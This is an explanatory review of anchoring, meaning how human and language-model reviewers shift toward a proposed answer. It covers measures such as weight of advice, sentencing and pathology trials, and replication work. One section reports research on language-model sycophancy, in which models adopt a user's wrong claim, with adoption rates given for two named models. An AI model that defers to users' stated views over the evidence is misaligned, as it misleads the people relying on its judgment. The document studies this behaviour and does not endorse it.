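# Anchoring of human and language-model reviewers on a proposed answer

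## What anchoring on a proposed answer is and how it is measured

Reviewers who see a proposed answer before forming their own view tend to end up closer to it than reviewers who have not seen it. This tendency is called anchoring. The proposed answer, or *proposal*, can be a colleague's diagnosis, a score from a computer program, an earlier grade, or a guess that a user includes in a question. The reviewer can be a person or a language model. Psychologists described the effect for numerical estimates in the 1970s. It is relevant to any procedure in which a reviewer has to decide whether a finished answer is right.

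Suppose a pathologist looks at a patch of stained tissue and estimates that 40 per cent of its cells are tumour cells. Two weeks later, the pathologist sees the same patch with a program's estimate of 60 per cent beside it and writes 46. These numbers are invented, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts judge 20 such patches twice, first without help and then with an AI's estimate on the screen. The first reading is a *blind review*, meaning that the reviewer doesn't see the proposed answer.

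The tissue did not change between the readings, so the 60 is the obvious explanation for the six-point difference, though a person who repeats a visual estimate after two weeks may well give a different number anyway. We also cannot tell from the two readings whether the change was a mistake. The second reading is more accurate than the first if the true share is 55 per cent, but less accurate if it is 35 per cent.

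### When moving towards a proposal is right

A proposal from a competent source is evidence, and Bayes' rule says how far it should move a reviewer. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis 40 per cent likely, and knows that a colleague names it in 80 per cent of such patients who have the disease and in 20 per cent of those who do not. If the colleague names it, the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

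Staying at 40 per cent would ignore the colleague's opinion, and going to 95 would give it too much weight. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) apply this comparison to language models. They ask a model for its starting probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the updated probability should be, and compare it with the probability the model gives after seeing the evidence.

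Experiments on groups mostly show that hearing from others helps. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) reports that people in a study by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) estimated more accurately when given the group's statistics or arguments than when given nothing. The 2015 paper aimed to examine a contrary result from Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in which statistical feedback did not make groups more accurate.

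Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, hold that a single revision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by how the answer turned out. A reviewer can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported assertion that happens to be true. Outcomes become informative over many cases, because a reviewer who weighs proposals well should end up with fewer errors than one who weighs them badly.

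An *anchor* is any value or conclusion that pulls later judgments towards itself, whether or not it carries information. The error is the part of the pull that the information does not justify. The whole pull is error when the anchor is a number from a wheel of fortune, but there may be no error when it is a competent colleague's diagnosis. For this reason Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to applying the term "anchoring bias" to people who follow AI advice. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, treat the ability to tell credible advice from an arbitrary anchor as a major part of taking advice rationally.

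### Neighbouring biases

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It includes omission errors, where a user overlooks something because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where the user adopts a wrong output. Anchoring overlaps with commission errors, and Rosbach and colleagues regard it as a facet of automation bias. That fits their setting, where a program proposes the answer, but anchoring can also occur without a machine, as when a colleague's diagnosis sways a pathologist.

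*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for, or give more credit to, evidence for a view one already holds. That view may be entirely one's own, but an anchor can also trigger the bias. For example, a pathologist who has read "60 per cent" may start searching for tumour cells. It is impossible to tell from the final estimate alone whether this happened.

Reviewers can also move too little toward a proposed answer. *Egocentric discounting* means favouring one's own first view and giving someone else's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring among its causes, with the person's own first estimate as the anchor. The order of judging and seeing the proposal therefore matters. In the *assess-first order*, the reviewer records a judgment, then sees the proposal and may revise. In the *disclosure-first order*, the reviewer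 sees the proposal before making any judgment, and so has no recorded view to anchor on.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with a view that the user has stated. Shapira and colleagues found that seeking approval accounts for little of it on factual questions, although researchers usually explain it that way. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer had little effect on how far the user's false belief swayed it.

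Sycophancy seems to be partly anchoring, with the user as the proposer. A low rate of agreement doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that rejects wrong suggestions may also reject correct ones. In a further comparison, half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. It adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent.

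### Experiments that can show an error

Comparing judgments made with and without a proposed answer shows whether the proposal changes them. To show that the change is an error, an experimenter must also control how much information the proposal carries about the correct answer. Random proposals are the cleanest control because they carry none, although a participant who does not know that the proposal is random may reasonably take it as a hint.

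Deliberately wrong proposals are closer to real work, but the comparison group must be chosen carefully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 per cent in the group with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent in the group with flawed advice.

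The trial attributes the drop to automation bias, but both groups had access to AI advice. The gap between them therefore reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice in three cases. A physician who ignored the flawed recommendations could still have scored below the group with sound ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include people who may never have seen the planted errors. A third group without any advice would have helped to separate these effects.

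That control, together with known correct answers, lets an experimenter count the errors that a proposal causes and the ones it prevents. Where no correct answer exists, as with moral judgments, Atwell and colleagues vary the source of the opinion. They ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed person's opinion, then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. Any further shift at the last step is due to the opinion being the user's. Subtracting the shift caused by the unnamed person's opinion may understate sycophancy, because a model can read that opinion as a hint of where the user leans. Atwell and colleagues expect some of this.

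### Measures of movement and of harm

The *anchoring index* compares two groups that see different anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate of high-anchor group − median estimate of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor).

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. If one group sees 80 and the other 20, and their median estimates are 59 and 35, the index is 24/60, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the medians were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman, whose 1995 method later studies followed, first had a separate group make estimates without an anchor. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, and asked each anchored participant whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor before asking for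 an estimate. Researchers can also use the unanchored estimates to check whether one anchor has a stronger effect than the other. The index describes groups, so it doesn't measure how far any one person's estimate moved.

*Weight of advice* does that. With I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate,

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I).

For the pathologist who went from 40 to 46 after seeing 60, this ratio is 6/20, or 0.3, meaning the estimate moved 30 per cent of the way to the advice. That is typical. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 30 per cent from earlier research, and *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the common range at 0.2 to 0.3.

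Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low or too high depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the reviewer. Rosbach and colleagues give 0.5 as the generally rational weight for well-meant advice that is independent of the reviewer's own estimate, which assumes that the two are about equally accurate. If both make unbiased, independent errors, the best weight for the advice is the variance of the reviewer's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. A weight of 0.3 is therefore too low for an adviser with a quarter of the reviewer's variance, where the best weight is 0.8, and too high for one with nine times the variance, where it is 0.1.

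Different behaviors can also produce the same average. Himmelstein and Budescu describe three clusters of judgments: those that ignore the advice, those that adopt it completely, and those in between. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from 30 people in 100 copying it instead of reviewing while the other 70 ignore it.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and gives extreme values when the two are nearly equal. Some researchers clip values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect. Others use absolute distances, |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), which keeps the result in that range but loses the direction of the change. If the pathologist had reacted against the program and gone down to 34, the weight of advice would be −0.3, but the absolute version would be about 0.19, as if the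 estimate had moved slightly toward the advice.

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can count how often seeing the proposal changes whether a judgment is correct. A *harmful flip* is a judgment that is correct without the proposal and wrong with it, which medical studies call a negative consultation. A *helpful flip* is wrong without the proposal and correct with it. Reporting only harmful flips can make a proposal seem more harmful than it is, because it leaves out the errors the proposal corrected.

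The rate of harmful flips depends heavily on the denominator. Six harmful flips in 100 readings make 6 per cent, but if only 20 of those readings paired a correct first answer with a wrong proposal, the rate is 30 per cent of the cases where a harmful flip was possible. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all the AI-assisted readings. They also count an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of 25 per cent tumour cells as the truth, because a DNA test needs that share. A shift from 22 to 28 per cent therefore changes whether an estimate counts as correct, but an equally large shift from 40 to 46 does not.

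### Deference in 100 proposals

An invented example shows how the same deference can help or hurt. A reviewer checks 100 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. Working blind, the reviewer answers independently and objects to any proposal that doesn't match. The reviewer catches 16 of the 20 wrong proposals (80 per cent) and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 good ones (10 per cent). With the 4 wrong proposals missed, that makes 12 errors.

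Now the reviewer sees each proposal first and drops a quarter of each kind of objection, 4 of the 16 justified ones and 2 of the 8 mistaken ones.

| Wrong proposals in 100 | Review | Faults missed | Good proposals rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Blind | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | Proposal visible | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | Blind | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | Proposal visible | 2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

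When only 5 proposals are wrong, the deference lowers total errors from 10.5 to about 9.1, because most of the blind reviewer's objections were mistaken. Missed faults still double, from 1 to 2. The deference leaves total errors unchanged when about 11 in 100 proposals are wrong, because the blind reviewer then makes as many justified objections as mistaken ones.

This comparison treats a missed fault and a needless rejection as equally bad. In the case with 5 wrong proposals, deference adds one missed fault and prevents about 2.4 needless rejections, so it does more harm than good if a missed fault is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless rejection. A reviewer who used the proposals as evidence, dropping weak objections and keeping strong ones, would do better than either row of the table.

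### Why an anchored review adds less information

A second opinion is useful when it differs from the first. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues examined 99,013 screening mammograms that two readers had each judged blind. The first reader's recalls detected 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of them had cancer. A second reader who dropped a quarter of those disagreements at random would have missed about 20 cancers and spared about 130 women a recall that found no cancer.

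With numerical estimates, anchoring can make the combined estimate worse even as it improves the reviewer's own. Suppose a proposal and a blind review have independent errors, each with variance 1. Their average has variance 0.5. If the reviewer instead sees the proposal and moves halfway towards it, the variance of the review falls from 1 to 0.5. But anyone who then averages the proposal and the review as if they were independent gives the proposal three quarters of the weight, and the average has variance 0.625. Someone who knew exactly how far the reviewer had moved could correct for this, but in practice nobody knows. If the reviewer defers completely, the average has variance 1, the same as the proposal alone.

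Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, proved the general point: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small one. A common approximation for n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates the effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine *LLM judges*, large language models that grade or verify work. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine count as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates an effective number of about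 3.5 for ten open-weight judges and 1.4 for three more accurate frontier judges from different companies. The effective number measures lost independence and does not predict accuracy, since a majority vote of those three frontier judges was still right 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

These judges' errors coincided even though none of them had seen another's verdict. Showing each judge the previous answer would add another source of dependence.

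Agreement is most misleading to the person who made the proposal. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models someone who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and receives examples that the chatbot generated as if the hypothesis were true. If people treat these examples as independent evidence and update by Bayes' rule, they get no closer to the truth as a population.

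## Random numbers as anchors: the wheel of fortune and its replications

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) found that a number from a wheel of fortune moves people's estimates, even though such a number, unlike a chatbot's made-to-order examples, doesn't look like evidence. Most later work on anchoring starts from their experiment.

Participants estimated several percentages, among them the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel with numbers from 0 to 100 while the participants watched. They first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave an estimate by moving up or down from that number. For the UN question, the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the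 group that saw 65, so

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36.

Since the wheel carried no information about the UN, any gap between the groups' estimates beyond chance is error. The published description is a single paragraph that reports no sample size and no group that saw no number, so it doesn't show whether 10 shifted estimates more than 65 did. Participants were also told to start from the wheel's number, so the experiment is a weaker guide to how people respond to a number they merely happen to see.

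An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough for only the first few multiplications, which give a larger result in the descending version. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320.

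### Estate agents and lawyers

Few people care much about the make-up of the UN, and professionals might resist anchors better on problems they know. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and value it. Everyone received the same information except the listing price. According to EdgeProp, a property website, agents who saw the highest listing price, $149,900, valued the house at $128,754 on average. Those who saw the lowest, $119,900, valued it at about $114,000. A difference of $30,000 in the listing price moved the average valuation by almost $15,000, an index of about 49 per cent. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with agents and students, reports an index of 67 per cent for the agents.

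But a listing price is plausible information, because sellers usually set it on the advice of an agent who will have looked at recent sales. An agent in the experiment who didn't know that researchers had made up the price had good reason to give it some weight, and we can't tell from the experiment how much weight would have been too much.

The agents' reports about their own reasoning are more troubling. Interest.co.nz, a financial news site, reports that 81 per cent of agents and 63 per cent of the amateurs, who were students, said the listing price had no effect on them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, contrasts students who admitted the influence with agents who denied it, but on these figures most of the students denied it too.

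Studies of criminal sentencing come closer to the wheel of fortune. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges read a case file and then a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. The judges knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. Those who saw 34 months still gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who saw 12.

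*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) took its anchor from a dice roll because even a student's opinion might conceivably be informative. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. Participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then rolled dice, which were loaded to give 3 or 9 months, to produce the prosecutor's demand, and wrote the result on their own questionnaire. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge.

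In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Kahneman gives the average sentences as 5 months after a roll of 3 and 8 months after a roll of 9. He describes the participants as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, but Englich, who ran the study, describes them as junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal cases. In a companion experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read instructions stating that the sentencing demand was a random number. They too gave longer sentences after the higher demand.

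Afterwards, 79 per cent of the dice-rollers said that the demand had been irrelevant to their decision. The other 21 per cent may have believed that a dice roll can help determine a just sentence. But Englich suggests that, because they were asked after sentencing, some of them may have noticed that the demand had influenced them.

| Anchor | Who judged | Anchor values | Typical answers | Index | Could it be informative? |
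|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | Study participants | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 | No |
| Listing price | Estate agents | $119,900 and $149,900 | About $114,000 and $129,000 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Student's demand | Judges | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | 0.36 | Barely |
| Loaded dice | Junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | 5 and 8 months | 0.50 | No |

Only the wheel's index uses medians. The others use averages, and the tasks differ so much that the ranking means little.

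Experience did not reduce the anchoring effect in these studies. Specialists in criminal law were influenced as much as other lawyers, although they felt more certain of their sentences. Participants' certainty did not correlate with the size of the bias.

Englich also reports an experiment on defence attorneys, whose job was to resist the anchor. They read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence themselves. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences. None said they had tried to meet the prosecutor halfway, and they described strategies such as asking for the lowest possible sentence. The researchers then gave each attorney's recommendation, along with the prosecutor's demand, to another group acting as judges. The judges' sentences also rose with the prosecutor's demand, mostly through its effect on the defence recommendation.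 A second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion can pass the anchor on while sincerely arguing against it.

Almost all of these experiments make participants say whether the anchor is too high or too low before they give a sentence, and this artificial step may cause part of the effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that a wish to be consistent with that first answer could alone produce an effect, and that in one of Englich's studies the effect could disappear when participants did not have to evaluate the demand. They dropped the comparison from their own experiment, in which 475 law students sentenced a man for manslaughter. The prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months and the defence for 27 or 75. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences, so the comparison isn't always necessary. But a demand from a real party to the case may contain a legal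 judgment, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that following it could be a rational use of a cue.

### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. In Epley and Gilovich's (2001) version, a person first asks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, the person moves some way from it and asks again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose that most participants considered anything from 25 to 45 per cent plausible for the UN question. Someone who came down from 65 would stop at 45, and someone who came up from 10 would stop at 25, which were the median answers of the two groups.

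The multiplication task supports this account, and so do people's reports of how they adjust. Frech and colleagues (2020) asked participants in a price negotiation to write down every step of their adjustment, and the steps went in one direction and became smaller. The account is less convincing for an anchor that is already plausible, such as a listing price, because nobody has a reason to adjust away from it.

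If adjusting takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after being told that each river was shorter than a figure twice its real length or longer than a figure half its real length. The anchors moved estimates by 1,567 kilometres on average, but a two-minute limit made no significant difference. This study alone is not decisive, because people with the limit worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more pressure.

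Another of the studies used questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, such as the height of the tallest redwood, and gave some participants only seven seconds to answer. Their average response time fell from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, and the anchoring effect again stayed about the same. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Adjustment could still take less than a second, since the theory never specified its speed, but Röseler and colleagues find that unlikely because people can describe their steps. They would abandon the idea that people adjust in only one direction, and they suggest that people may move back and forth.

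Mussweiler and Strack proposed a different process, *selective accessibility*. To decide whether a sentence should be higher or lower than nine months, a judge first considers whether nine months could be right. To do so, the judge looks for facts that would fit that sentence, such as the eleven earlier thefts. When the judge then chooses a sentence, those facts come to mind more easily than facts in the defendant's favour.

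Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this by adding a task to the dice procedure. After participants had compared the demand with the right sentence, but before they passed sentence, they sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Those who had rolled the high demand recognised incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled the low one. In an earlier experiment by Mussweiler and Strack (2000), people asked whether an average new car costs more or less than 40,000 marks recognised names such as Mercedes and BMW faster than people asked about 20,000 marks.

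If this theory is right, an anchored reviewer can give honest reasons for a conclusion and still have considered only one side of the evidence. But Harris and colleagues (2019) could not replicate a key result, and Bahník (2021) found that anchors did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified.

Frederick and Mochon (2012) argue that an anchor often changes how a person uses the response scale without changing their view of the object. In one experiment, people who had first estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds. After a small number, 1,000 pounds sounds like more, so they presumably gave lower figures without thinking of the giraffe as a smaller animal. In support of this account, the paper reports that a number changed answers on its own scale but did not affect related judgments on other scales.

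This *scale distortion* would also explain why the anchoring effect largely disappeared in two of the four time-pressure studies, where participants marked a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that trial judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. Part of the error may therefore arise when a reviewer turns a view of the case into a number. Scale distortion less easily explains an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate had less effect on estimates of its width than on estimates of its height, although both are in metres.

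There is no agreed theory of anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, attribute this partly to contradictory findings and failed replications, which make it hard to know what a theory has to explain.

### How the effect replicated

The basic effect has held up much better than its explanations. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated classic psychology experiments in 36 samples. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that the anchoring effects were two to three times as large as the original ones. The anchors in that project were true statements, though. For example, one group learned that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and another that it is less than 6,000. It is sensible to use such information, and each statement rules out answers that the other allows, so we can infer little about the wheel of fortune from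 the size of these effects.

The Open Anchoring Quest collects individual answers, including data that researchers had never published. Its 2022 version contained 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people from 96 studies. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found no difference in effect size between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered and non-preregistered studies. This is good evidence that selective publication did not create the effect.

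The largest meta-analysis is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. It combines 2,601 effects, with an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. Unlike the Open Anchoring Quest, it found extensive publication bias, but the effect stayed large after a correction for that bias. Effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it referred to a different kind of quantity from the one people were estimating, or when people saw it only incidentally.

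The result for random numbers matters most here because it suggests that people distinguish, to some extent, between numbers that could be informative and numbers that could not. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) used a die roll to set a price and asked participants whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. The price had no detectable effect on what participants then said the bottle was worth to them. This appears to contradict the dice study with lawyers. But the lawyers' number was labeled as a prosecutor's demand and was a possible sentence for the crime, so they may have slipped into treating it as a real demand. Another possible explanation is that people know their own taste in wine better than they know the correct punishment for a twelfth theft.

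Anchors generally have weaker effects on prices. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for a product or accept to sell it. They found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments.

The effect is larger in law. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues (2021), which found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. If the studies without a control group compared a high anchor with a low one, a larger figure would be expected because it combines the effects of both anchors. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias.

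Incidental anchors have the worst replication record. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that a number could influence an estimate even when it was only in the background, such as in a restaurant's name. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* rejects this finding, and Shanks and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion from new studies and a meta-analysis. Röseler and colleagues (2021) also failed, in two large preregistered attempts, to replicate a reported effect of subliminal anchors, which appear too briefly for people to notice. So a stray number on a reviewer's desk is probably harmless, but a proposed answer is not incidental, because the reviewer's task is to judge it.

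Researchers can't yet measure which reviewers are most easily anchored. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) drew on more than 50,000 estimates and found no evidence that susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait. People who were strongly influenced by an anchor on one question were not reliably the ones influenced on the next. An organisation therefore can't prevent anchoring by testing its reviewers and picking the resistant ones.

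### Warnings, incentives and "consider the opposite"

Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. Wilson and colleagues (1996) asked participants how many physicians the local phone book listed. The researchers warned some participants that a number they had seen earlier would contaminate their answers and asked them to correct for it. Every group that had seen the number still gave higher estimates than a control group that had not. A replication project by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022) also found that forewarning made no difference.

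The evidence on payment is less clear. Tversky and Kahneman offered money for accurate answers, and the effect of the wheel did not shrink, but Schley and Weingarten found smaller or absent effects in studies with incentives. There may be too little data, since only 694 of the 21,359 people in the Open Anchoring Quest were in studies that paid for accuracy. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argued that incentives work better when people know which way to adjust, because otherwise people who want to be accurate may move back towards an anchor as easily as away from it.

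*Consider the opposite* asks people to look for reasons the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tried it on 60 German car experts, who valued a used car after hearing a suggested price of 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' average valuations differed by about 1,000 marks. When the experimenter first asked for arguments against the suggested price, the gap fell to about 350 marks and the index fell from roughly 0.47 to 0.16.

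That is a large reduction for one question, and we would expect it from selective accessibility, because the experts had to recall facts that did not fit the anchor. But asking what is wrong with a price also suggests that something is, so some of the experts may have given the price less weight.

Reading someone else's counterarguments may not have the same benefit. Englich and Rost (2006) gave participants who had to pass sentence either three strong or three weak arguments for the defence. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentences, but the quality of the arguments did not, even though participants could tell which arguments were strong.

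Another idea is to counter the first anchor with a second. Englich and Rost found that a prosecutor's demand of 3 or 9 months made no difference when participants had already read the defence's demand of 1 month. Englich concluded that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke first. But in Imhoff and Nickolaus's study of 475 students, the sentences the students chose did not depend on which side came first.

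Their data best fit a pattern in which some students followed the prosecution and others followed the defence. The average sentence could then look like a sensible compromise while the individual sentences were far apart, and that average would do little for a defendant sentenced by one judge. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also consider counter-anchors ineffective, because decision-makers tend to focus on one number. They have more hope for sentencing guidelines, which limit how far any anchor can move a sentence, and for keeping the anchor away from the judge. A judge can hardly avoid hearing the prosecutor's demand, but many other reviewers could do their work before seeing a proposed answer.

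## Pathologists told a colleague's first diagnosis

Most pathologists who give a second opinion on a biopsy would rather know the first pathologist's diagnosis before examining the slide, though they could easily examine it first. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of how much this knowledge changes the second diagnosis. The first diagnosis was a real opinion from a qualified colleague, unlike a sentencing demand set by loaded dice, so some movement towards it could be reasonable.

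The participants were 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope. They sorted biopsies of melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment-producing cells that range from harmless moles to melanoma, into five classes. Class I covers ordinary moles and mild abnormalities, class II covers moderate abnormalities, and class III covers severe abnormalities and melanoma still confined to the surface layer of the skin. Class IV covers earlier-stage invasive melanoma, and class V covers later-stage invasive melanoma.

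In the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*, researchers divided 90 biopsies into five sets of 18 and gave each participant one set. Participants first read their set blind. At least 12 months later, the researchers sent them the same 18 biopsies without telling them they were the same. For a random subset of the biopsies, participants now saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis, which was randomly assigned to be in either a more severe or a less severe class than their own first reading. For the rest, the researchers said that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two phases produced 5,322 readings.

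### Why the trial needed a control group

Suppose a pathologist places a biopsy in class II, then sees it again a year later with a colleague's diagnosis of class III and chooses class III. The colleague's diagnosis may have caused the change, but the pathologist might have changed their mind anyway. These biopsies are hard to classify, and different pathologists can give the same one very different diagnoses, as the University of Washington notes.

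If an experimenter picks first diagnoses that disagree with the participant and counts only moves towards them, self-correction can look like influence. When someone's first reading was too low, most other pathologists will have gone higher, and the participant is likely to go higher on a second look anyway. The readings with no first diagnosis show how often participants moved up or down unaided. Elmore and colleagues also adjusted for the class of the first reading, since nobody can move up from class V or down from class I.

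They report the effect as a *relative risk*. For upward moves, this is the share of readings that moved to a higher class after a more severe first diagnosis, divided by the share that did so with no first diagnosis. It was 1.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). For downward moves after a less severe first diagnosis, it was 1.38 (1.19 to 1.59). As a hypothetical example, if 20 in 100 readings would have moved up with no first diagnosis, about 30 would move up after a more severe one.

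A relative risk of 1.52 means that about a third (0.52/1.52) of the upward moves that followed the first diagnosis would not have happened without it, whatever the unaided rate was. For downward moves the share is a little over a quarter. Elmore attributed the larger upward effect to pathologists' fear of missing something, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Correct diagnoses lost and wrong ones repaired

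A change of class can be an improvement, so the researchers compared the first readings with a consensus diagnosis from experts. The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news outlet, gives separate relative risks for participants whose first reading was right and those whose first reading was wrong.

| First reading | Upward moves after a more severe diagnosis | Downward moves after a less severe diagnosis |
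|---|---|---|
| All | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) | 1.38 (1.19–1.59) |
| Correct | 1.96 (1.31–2.93) | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) |
| Wrong | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) | 1.32 (1.07–1.64) |

A harmful flip is any move away from a correct class. Seeing a more severe diagnosis almost doubled the rate of harmful flips to a more severe class, and seeing a less severe one raised the rate of harmful flips to a less severe class by 37 per cent. A diagnosis that is too severe may lead to unnecessary treatment, and one that is not severe enough may leave a melanoma under-treated.

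These ratios do not show how many correct diagnoses were lost. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that 47 per cent gave an incorrect second diagnosis after a correct first one, but it's unclear what this is a percentage of. There is also no control figure for comparison, and some correct readings would have changed without any influence.

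The ratios are even less informative about how often participants corrected a wrong diagnosis. Someone who had been wrong and then moved towards the colleague's diagnosis might have reached the right class or another wrong one. If the true class was III, for example, a reader who moved from II to IV was still wrong. According to the trial's abstract, first diagnoses swayed participants away from correct answers, but it gives no matching figure for changes from wrong to right, so we can't work out the net effect on accuracy.

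The relative risk of 1.96 may also make the harm to correct readers look larger than the harm to readers who were wrong, because correct readings probably move less often on their own. If 10 in 100 correct readings would have moved up without the colleague's diagnosis, a relative risk of 1.96 adds about 10 more. If 25 in 100 wrong readings would have moved up without it, a relative risk of 1.46 adds about 12.

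The design favours harmful flips because the colleague's diagnosis always differed from the participant's first reading, so it was wrong whenever that reading was right. This was true even for a biopsy that nearly everyone diagnosed correctly, where a colleague in ordinary practice would usually have agreed. When two equally skilled pathologists do disagree in practice, each is as likely as the other to be right, so showing the second pathologist the first opinion offers about as many chances to correct a wrong diagnosis as to replace a right one.

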